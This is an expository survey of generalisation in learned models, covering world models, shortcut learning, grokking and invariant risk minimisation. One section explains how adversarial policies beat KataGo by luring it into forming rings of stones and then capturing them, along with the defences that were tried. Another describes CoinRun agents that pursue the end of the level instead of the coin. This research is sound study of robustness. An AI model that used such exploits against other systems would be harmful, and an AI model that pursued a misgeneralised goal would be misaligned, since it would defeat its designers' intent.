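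A partly false model can be the better choice for a single task. Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training models of limited size on small problems such as moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. One method fitted the observed transitions as closely as possible, and the other optimized for value equivalence. Policies based on the value-equivalent models earned more reward, especially when the models were very small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that classical methods don't account for how the model will be used and may model irrelevant features of the environment. Value equivalence thus defines mathematically what it means for a model to be adequate for a purpose, where the policies and functions specify the purpose.

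### MuZero

DeepMind's program MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games. Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence helps to explain its success. MuZero turns its current observation into an internal state. A learned dynamics function then predicts the reward and the next internal state for each action MuZero considers. Another function computes a value and a policy prior, which is a set of probabilities for the next action, from any internal state.

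During training, MuZero runs its model forward for K steps along actions that it really took, and adds up three errors at each step:

Σ_k [ ℓ_r(u_k, r_{t+k}) + ℓ_p(p_k, q_{t+k}) + ℓ_v(v_k, G_{t+k}) ].

The first term compares the predicted reward u with the actual reward r. The second compares the policy prior p with q, the share of MuZero's search that went to each action. The last compares the predicted value v with G, the discounted sum of the next n actual rewards and the search's estimate of what follows them. No term compares the internal state with the next observation. If two situations have the same rewards, search results and values for the actions that MuZero tries, the loss does not train it to represent them differently.

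*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with those the real environment gave. When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the error was close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily over more steps, even though no test ran further ahead than training had. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

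The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. Models from early in training were also inaccurate about the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

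To see how much the model alone could support, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and compared two ways of choosing which actions to explore. MuZero normally explores the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c sets the weight of the second term. An action with a low prior p(a) gets few tries. In what the researchers call free search, every action has the same prior. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

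With the policy prior restored, planning did modestly better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the researchers also found that the model's errors along the paths the search explored were smaller with the prior than without it. The prior favours actions that the agent often takes, for which the model has the most data, so it keeps the search where the model is accurate. Breakout is weaker evidence for this explanation, because guiding the search with the prior helped no more with the learned model than with the true environment.

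### Data from a single policy

The trouble with unfamiliar actions is not specific to MuZero's loss. *AnyGoal* shows that it can arise even when a model receives the complete state and has to predict the complete next state. Let T(z, a) be the state that really follows when an agent takes action a in state z, and suppose that all the data come from one policy that always chooses the action π(z). The data then constrain the model's predictions for T(z, π(z)), but say nothing about T(z, a) for any other action. A model that ignores the action it receives and always predicts

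T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

has zero error on the training data. For example, if every recorded driver brakes at red lights, a model can learn that cars slow down at red lights without learning what the brake does. Planning exposes the mistake, since it means comparing actions that the recorded drivers did not take.

The benchmark that accompanies this argument tests models on new goals in familiar environments. In Push-T, the training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, so in the recordings it nearly always moves towards the block. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block across the target at the opposite angle, and in the anti-goal task it must push the block away from the target. These tasks combine positions and actions that are individually familiar from training in new ways. The table gives the percentage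 of test episodes in which a planner using each model reached its goal. Three of the models work from images, and the last is a transformer that receives the true positions and angles.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Predictor given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 11.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
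| Anti-goal | 56.7 | 42.0 | 50.7 | 81.3 |

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM did much worse on Avoid-T, although it only requires moving around. Further tests suggest that ignored actions are part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the recorded action with a different one, the predicted outcome changed less in situations where the recordings strongly favoured one kind of movement. (Low sensitivity to the action is not an error in itself, since some actions really do make little difference.)

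The predictor that received the true state succeeded in every Avoid-T episode, so the shortcut is possible but not inevitable. The formal argument assumes exactly one action per state, and recordings with more variety constrain a model more. Tasks that involve pushing were harder for this predictor too. Its prediction error over five time steps was tiny on Push-T, 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T, and about 476 times as large on Stack-T. Moving freely has much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block.

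The Sensorimotor World Model is closely related to LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer which action came between two successive observations. This objective penalises a representation that loses the effects of actions, and the model did as well on Avoid-T as on its training task. The objective did not help with pushing in new ways, and the model's success rate on Stack-T was the lowest of the four.

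### High reward with inaccurate dynamics

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) extended the MuZero findings to newer agents. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, which all predict future internal states, on three simple simulated machines, including a cart that has to swing a pole upright. They started each model from a real situation, ran it forward with a recorded series of actions, and compared the internal state it predicted with the one it formed from the actual observations. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

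On the cart task, TD-MPC2's predictions scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received the true positions and velocities and 29.6% when it received images, but it solved the task in both cases. LeWorldModel's predictions from images scored 96.7%, but it failed the task. Each model is scored in its own internal space, so comparisons between models are rough. TD-MPC2 learns values and a policy from reward alongside its dynamics, and these can apparently make up for poor predictions. LeWorldModel trains without reward and then relies entirely on planning, and swinging up the pole takes much longer than the period its prediction test covered.

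To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards, values and actions, and planned with its dynamics alone. Agents with accurate dynamics performed as well as before, but the reward fell sharply for the image-based agents on the cart task and a pendulum task, whose dynamics were inaccurate. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of the dynamics on a task showed no correlation with the reward (−0.11).

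The test episodes used random actions, which a trained agent would seldom choose, so part of the inaccuracy may come from the weakness on unfamiliar behaviour that He and colleagues found in MuZero. That weakness cannot explain all of it, because agents given the true state did well on the same episodes. Images do not show velocity directly, and supplying it raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score on the cart task from 29.6% to 80.8% but changed its reward little. The agent could therefore earn a high reward without representing velocity accurately, even though the cart's motion depends on it.

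### Circular groups in Go

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, and it plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead using the rules of Go. Because it is given these rules, KataGo, unlike MuZero, does not have to learn what a move does to the board, but it must still learn which positions are good. In training, that judgement is tested mainly on positions that arise in games against itself.

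Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

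The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of each lost game, often until one move before the capture.

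The adversary lost to human amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Human players have also used it to beat several other leading Go programs. KataGo had learned to judge ordinary groups extremely well without learning a rule that also holds for rings. Such rings probably seldom decide games between copies of KataGo, so misjudging them would have lost it very few games in training.

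KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary beat the improved KataGo in 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. One of the others alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The table gives the results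 of new attacks on each defended program when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three attacks used rings. The transformer's vulnerability suggests that convolution is not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation, because a program that plays only opponents like itself has little chance to discover such positions. However, they did not test other training methods.

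The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program from the nine-round experiment, beat that program in 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and then lost to a variant. The variants differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These details make little difference to correct play, and human players find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

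## How neural networks fill in what the data leave open

KataGo gave confident evaluations of large rings, although its training had probably done little to constrain how it evaluated them. Where the data and the task leave a choice open, a network's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. This bias comes from the network's design and training. Researchers can predict some of its effects in simple networks.

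### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with a single input x and one layer of ReLUs computes

f(x) = c + Σ_i a_i · max(0, w_i x + b_i),

where training sets the numbers a_i, b_i, c and w_i. Each unit is flat on one side of the point x = −b_i/w_i and slopes on the other. Their sum is a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit, and beyond the outermost bend its slope never changes.

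Suppose the true process is x² and the training data run from 0 to 1. The network

f(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

gives the correct values at 0, 0.5 and 1 and joins them with straight lines. Its error between those points is never more than 0.0625. The last segment has a slope of 1.5, so at x = 3 the network predicts 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, where the truth is 9. Ten equal segments would reduce the largest error inside the range to 0.0025, but the prediction at x = 3 would only rise to 4.8. With more and more segments, the final slope approaches 2, the slope of x² at the edge of the data, and the prediction approaches 5.

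*Exactness at Inference* reports a similar limit in trained networks with twelve ReLUs. Raising the number of examples of x² from 5 to 150 reduced the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places within the range.

Because a network has a limited number of bends, its output must eventually become straight, but this doesn't show how soon. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that it happens quickly in an idealised case, an infinitely wide two-layer network trained in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope at distance t is within ε of its final value once t is of the order of 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks of different depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range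 with an R² above 0.99.

This bias helps when the true process is itself linear. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained could extrapolate linear functions, but not quadratics, cosines or square roots. Even for linear functions, the training data had to cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input always had the same value, because such data don't show how the output depends on that input. To extrapolate correctly, a network therefore needs both the ability to express the true function and data that distinguish it from other functions. In an example from *Exactness at Inference*, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but after training on three of them it does not produce the other forty-seven.

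Designers can sometimes build the non-linear part of a process into the network. The shortest distance to a point u on a map, using at most k roads, follows the rule

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d_{k−1}(v) + length of the road from v to u ].

If the network's design already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear. Such networks extrapolated well to unfamiliar maps, while networks that summed over neighbours did not. In a related test with bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues supplied the main term of the force law as an input, and predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. They had already provided part of the answer, as Aguilar and colleagues did by supplying sine and cosine inputs.

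Sigmoid and tanh units level off in both directions, so networks made from them do too. In *Exactness at Inference*, a sigmoid network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, and networks that use it also continue in straight lines. At x = 200, where x² is 40,000, a GELU network gave about 1,100.

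*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares how networks with different activation functions extrapolate when predicting how far soil sinks under a load. All the networks had low training errors, but outside the training range the typical error was 104 mm with ReLU and 32 mm with tanh or sigmoid. The sinking slows over time, so the tanh and sigmoid predictions were closer because they levelled off, although they did so too early.

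### Drift towards a constant

Straight-line growth makes some classifiers overconfident. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the differences between scores into probabilities. If the scores keep growing at different rates, the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far from their training data.

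Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this is a probability of 10% for each class. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average of the target values in the training data.

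The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three measures of error, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The result for Amazon product reviews is weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about misclassified inputs anyway.

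Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training, these matrices respond strongly only to a few patterns found in familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. The researchers calculated the output that the biases would produce alone and found that it was close to the optimal constant.

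Images altered specifically to fool a classifier were an exception. They produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the classifier's predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise was another exception, in a network that estimated age from photographs. The network's estimates drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained speckled noise, which raised the estimates. The researchers suggest that the network may have treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

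Straight-line growth and drift towards a constant largely concern different ways of leaving the training range. The results on straight lines and overconfidence describe inputs that move ever further in one direction. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every input value by ten multiplies the output by ten. A sketch of a familiar object, however, has pixel values in the normal range but a different pattern, which the weights may pass on only weakly. Straight-line growth is therefore most likely in networks with few inputs, an unlimited numerical output and no normalisation, while drift towards a constant is more typical of networks that process images or text.

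Normalisation limits the strength of the signal. A layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so a signal a thousand times stronger comes out at about the same size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed limit for every input. They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with larger surfaces. R² was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without. On proteins of familiar size, the figures were about 0.60 and 0.58.

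A network whose output is bounded can still be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a quadratic function, those with a layer norm levelled off while the true function kept rising. Predictions that settle at a constant can still be a useful default. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of eleven actions. The system could name one of ten classes, which earned 1 point if correct and lost 4 if wrong, or abstain, which earned 0. Naming any particular class earned −3.5 on average. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards the average reward for each action, and the system abstained more often.

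### Simple features and shortcuts

Inductive bias also matters when every part of an input looks familiar but several cues predict the training labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class.

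Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on images that were half digit and half photograph. The researchers then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits but did not change when they replaced the photographs. The photographs were not too difficult to learn, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

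Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. In their artificial datasets, they measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces are needed to form a boundary between the classes. The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. In one experiment, the simple feature could give only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, even though they had enough data to reach 100% when the researchers removed that feature.

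A network can learn something about a feature and still ignore it in its output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs, and finds that the strongest components in a spectral analysis of the networks do respond to the photographs. If that holds more widely, some failures come from how a network uses the features it has learned, and these may be easier to repair.

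A simple feature becomes a problem when it stops predicting the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are cases of this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one, and defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but during use it carries none. This definition excludes the digits above the photographs, which add no information because the photograph already determines the label. Networks can still prefer such a cue just because it is easier to learn.

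Medical images contain many such cues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one dataset. They did well on new X-rays from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset from other hospitals. The researchers then trained models on the second dataset, whose images all came from a single region, expecting it to contain fewer misleading cues. These models also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other.

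A drop in performance does not show which cue a network used, and the patients may also differ between hospitals. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, found a similar gap and suggest that networks can pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. The problem predates COVID-19. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia detectors across three hospital systems, using 158,323 X-rays.

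### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that these features cause failures when conditions change. Removing every misleading correlation would therefore not prevent all such failures. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks under a simplified model of the data.

A ReLU unit can become sensitive to the background of a picture even when the background does not help classify it. A training example changes the unit's weights only if the unit is active on it, and the change is proportional to the input, including the background. If a network learns to tell cows from horses and the same backgrounds occur equally often with both, the background's effects on a unit's weights tend to cancel while the unit is equally active on both animals, because the two classes push the weights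 in opposite directions. Once the unit responds mainly to cows, most changes come from cow pictures, and the background's effects no longer cancel. An unfamiliar background can then alter the unit's output.

Zhang and colleagues also trained student networks to reproduce the internal representations of a teacher network that generalised to new conditions, but the students still failed to generalise. Two networks can have matching outputs and representations on the training inputs and still differ in both on other inputs.

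### What decides between a shortcut and a rule

Early explanations stressed how easily a network can extract a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this a feature's availability, and found that it can outweigh how well the feature predicts the label. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two factors with the amount of training data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A model p that has N examples costs

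L(p) + N · D(p)

bits, where L(p) is the length of a description of the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds

(L_rule − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_rule).

If the rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves half a bit per example, it makes up the difference after 2,000 examples. If it saves only a twentieth of a bit, it needs 20,000. If the shortcut predicts the training data perfectly, as the digits did, the rule saves nothing, and no amount of such data will make up the difference.

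To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. In some experiments, the image also carried one of many small watermarks, which predicted the label well but required the network to memorise each pattern. The researchers varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks, and measured how much data the networks needed before they switched their main cue. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

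Networks trained on little data used the colour, and those trained on more data used the digit's shape. When watermarks were present, networks switched from the shape to the watermarks as the data increased further. More data from the same conditions can therefore move a network towards the true process, or away from it if a complicated cue predicts the training labels better.

To apply the theory, researchers estimate L by training a network on each cue separately and adding up the extra error it makes before it learns the cue. This avoids having to choose a programming language, which was the difficulty with Solomonoff's method, because the network determines what counts as simple. But researchers need to know the competing cues beforehand to train on them separately. The theory also assumes that a network uses only one cue at any moment, while the real networks shifted gradually from one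 cue to another.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that cues can also interact during training. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. The data also contain a simple cue that partly predicts the label. When a two-layer ReLU network is trained on these data, learning the simple cue eventually suppresses the true rule.

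### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns from rewards can face the same ambiguity about its goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Since collecting the coin always coincides with reaching the right-hand end, the rewards are consistent with either goal, however many levels there are.

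*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin after training. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent often runs into the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin in random places, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

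A little variety in training was enough to change this. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. Running to the end did not always earn the reward in these training levels, so it was no longer equivalent to collecting the coin.

### Grokking

Sometimes the bias of training leads a network to an exact rule. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. A network trained on some of these pairs may first memorise their answers and fail on the rest, then much later begin to answer the rest correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

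Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. The network represents each number as an angle. For a whole number k, the angles for a and b are 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, and the network stores their sines and cosines. It then combines them using identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/113,

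cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

These give the position on a circle after turning through both angles. With k = 1, the number 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159.3. Together they make one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the angle for 37. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

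cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

A single value of k would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 with k = 1, but it scores −0.61 with k = 40. The network adds the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers of this kind use between three and eight values. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by examining the weights and by removing individual components to see the effect.

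The improvement looks sudden, but the algorithm develops gradually. Nanda and colleagues identify three periods, in which the network memorises answers, forms the general algorithm, and then loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the last period to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training and so favours the general algorithm over the more complex memorised solution. Until the memorised solution fades, it interferes with the general one and keeps accuracy on new sums low.

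Related tasks can lead to the same method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition by using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so one can multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers thought the method was much less orderly because they analysed the network with a mathematical tool suited to addition.

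Models can learn the rules behind their data before they memorise examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on strings from an artificial grammar. The models learned much of the grammar before they began to copy training examples, and the time until copying began grew in proportion to the number of examples. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found that more complex rules take longer to learn, while the time a model takes to memorise its data stays about the same. In one run, the model learned the rule after 119,000 training steps and began to memorise after 492,000. If a rule is complex enough, a model should memorise its data before it learns the rule.

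The algorithm for modular addition gives the right answer for all 12,769 sums, including those the network never saw. But the unseen sums are new pairs of familiar numbers, and the training examples are normally a random sample of the same table, so the test sums come from the training distribution. The network learns a separate representation for each number from examples that contain it, so it has none for 113 or anything larger. Its training also contains no evidence that 100 + 50 is 150 in ordinary arithmetic.

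## What varied conditions teach a model, and what robustness implies

CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin once its position varied a little during training. Varied data can also separate a rule from a shortcut when a network learns from labelled examples, as long as the shortcut predicts the labels better in some of the data than in the rest. Ordinary training makes little use of such differences because it pools all the examples and minimises one average error. For example, the tumour classifier trained on slides from three hospitals did much worse on slides from another hospital.

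### Relations that hold in every environment

Causal modelling gives a reason to look for relations that stay the same across environments. A causal model treats a process as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without flu have one. These percentages depend on how the body reacts, so they can stay the same when an epidemic begins. But the chance that a feverish person has flu rises from 8% when 1% of people have flu to 69% when 20% do.

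*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) discusses research that treats changes in distribution as interventions on an underlying causal model. If this is accurate, an agent with the causal model needs to update only the few mechanisms the intervention affected. The paper shows that, for data with one cause and one effect, the causal model adapts much faster than a non-causal one when the intervention is on the cause, as in the epidemic.

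Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Each training example comes with a label for its environment e, such as the hospital it came from, and R_e is the average error in that environment. One part of the network, Φ, turns the input into features, and a final classifier, w, makes a prediction from them. The method chooses Φ and w to minimise

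Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every single environment.

The condition rules out features whose relation to the label varies, because each environment would then need a different final classifier. It is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when making the network's output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

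The best-known test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network has to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but the experimenters switched a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

A classifier of this kind outputs log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by that of the other. For colour, the best output is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one training environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so no single value suits both. For shape, it is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. The penalty therefore favours shape, although colour gives a lower average error. (It would not work if it considered only which label the network chose, since going by the colour is the most accurate rule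 in both training environments.)

Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

### Why invariance was hard to learn in practice

The coloured digits have a single misleading cue, and two environments are enough to expose it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model of data with many such cues. When the features are linear functions of the input, the method is guaranteed to find the invariant ones only if there are more training environments than independent misleading features. With fewer environments, some combination of misleading features can satisfy the condition in all of them and give a lower error than the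 invariant features.

The result for non-linear networks is worse. A network can almost satisfy the condition by using invariant features where the training environments supply most of their data and misleading features everywhere else. In a sufficiently different environment, it then behaves like a network trained in the ordinary way. This is another case of observational equivalence, because the training environments barely distinguish this network from one that uses invariant features everywhere.

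Kamath, Tangella and colleagues also found, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), that the practical penalty is weaker than the original condition. On simple problems much like the coloured digits, it can select a predictor that does worse in new environments than one produced by ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, had already compared it with many other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They gave every method the same kind of network and the same opportunity for tuning. None beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point in average accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% and invariant risk minimisation 65.4%.

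The scores in the comparison also depended heavily on how researchers chose settings such as λ. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5% when the settings were chosen using held-back data from the training environments. When they were chosen using data from the test environment itself, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. Much of the method's advantage on this problem therefore required information a user would not have before encountering the new environment.

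Later methods did improve on ordinary training in DomainBed. *SWAD* (2021), by Cha, Chun and colleagues, introduced one of the more successful, which averages a network's weights over part of its training and doesn't use the environment labels. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues question whether many popular benchmarks test for reliance on misleading cues. They point out that on these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in-distribution are also more accurate outside it, and argue that this should not happen if the new environments penalised such cues. On this view, DomainBed shows that ordinary training is hard to beat under the shifts in its datasets, which may be milder than a reversal of the main shortcut.

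### The good regulator theorem

These experiments test whether a training method produces a robust model. One can also start from a system that already copes well with its environment and ask what it must have learned. The oldest well-known theorem of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

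In their theorem, a system produces an event S, a regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome never varies. Suppose that an autopilot sometimes responds to the same gust of wind in ways that lead to different courses. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common of these courses would make the outcome more predictable. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes from the same event. It may still vary its response when this makes no difference to the outcome, but that is needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its responses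 are a function of the system's events.

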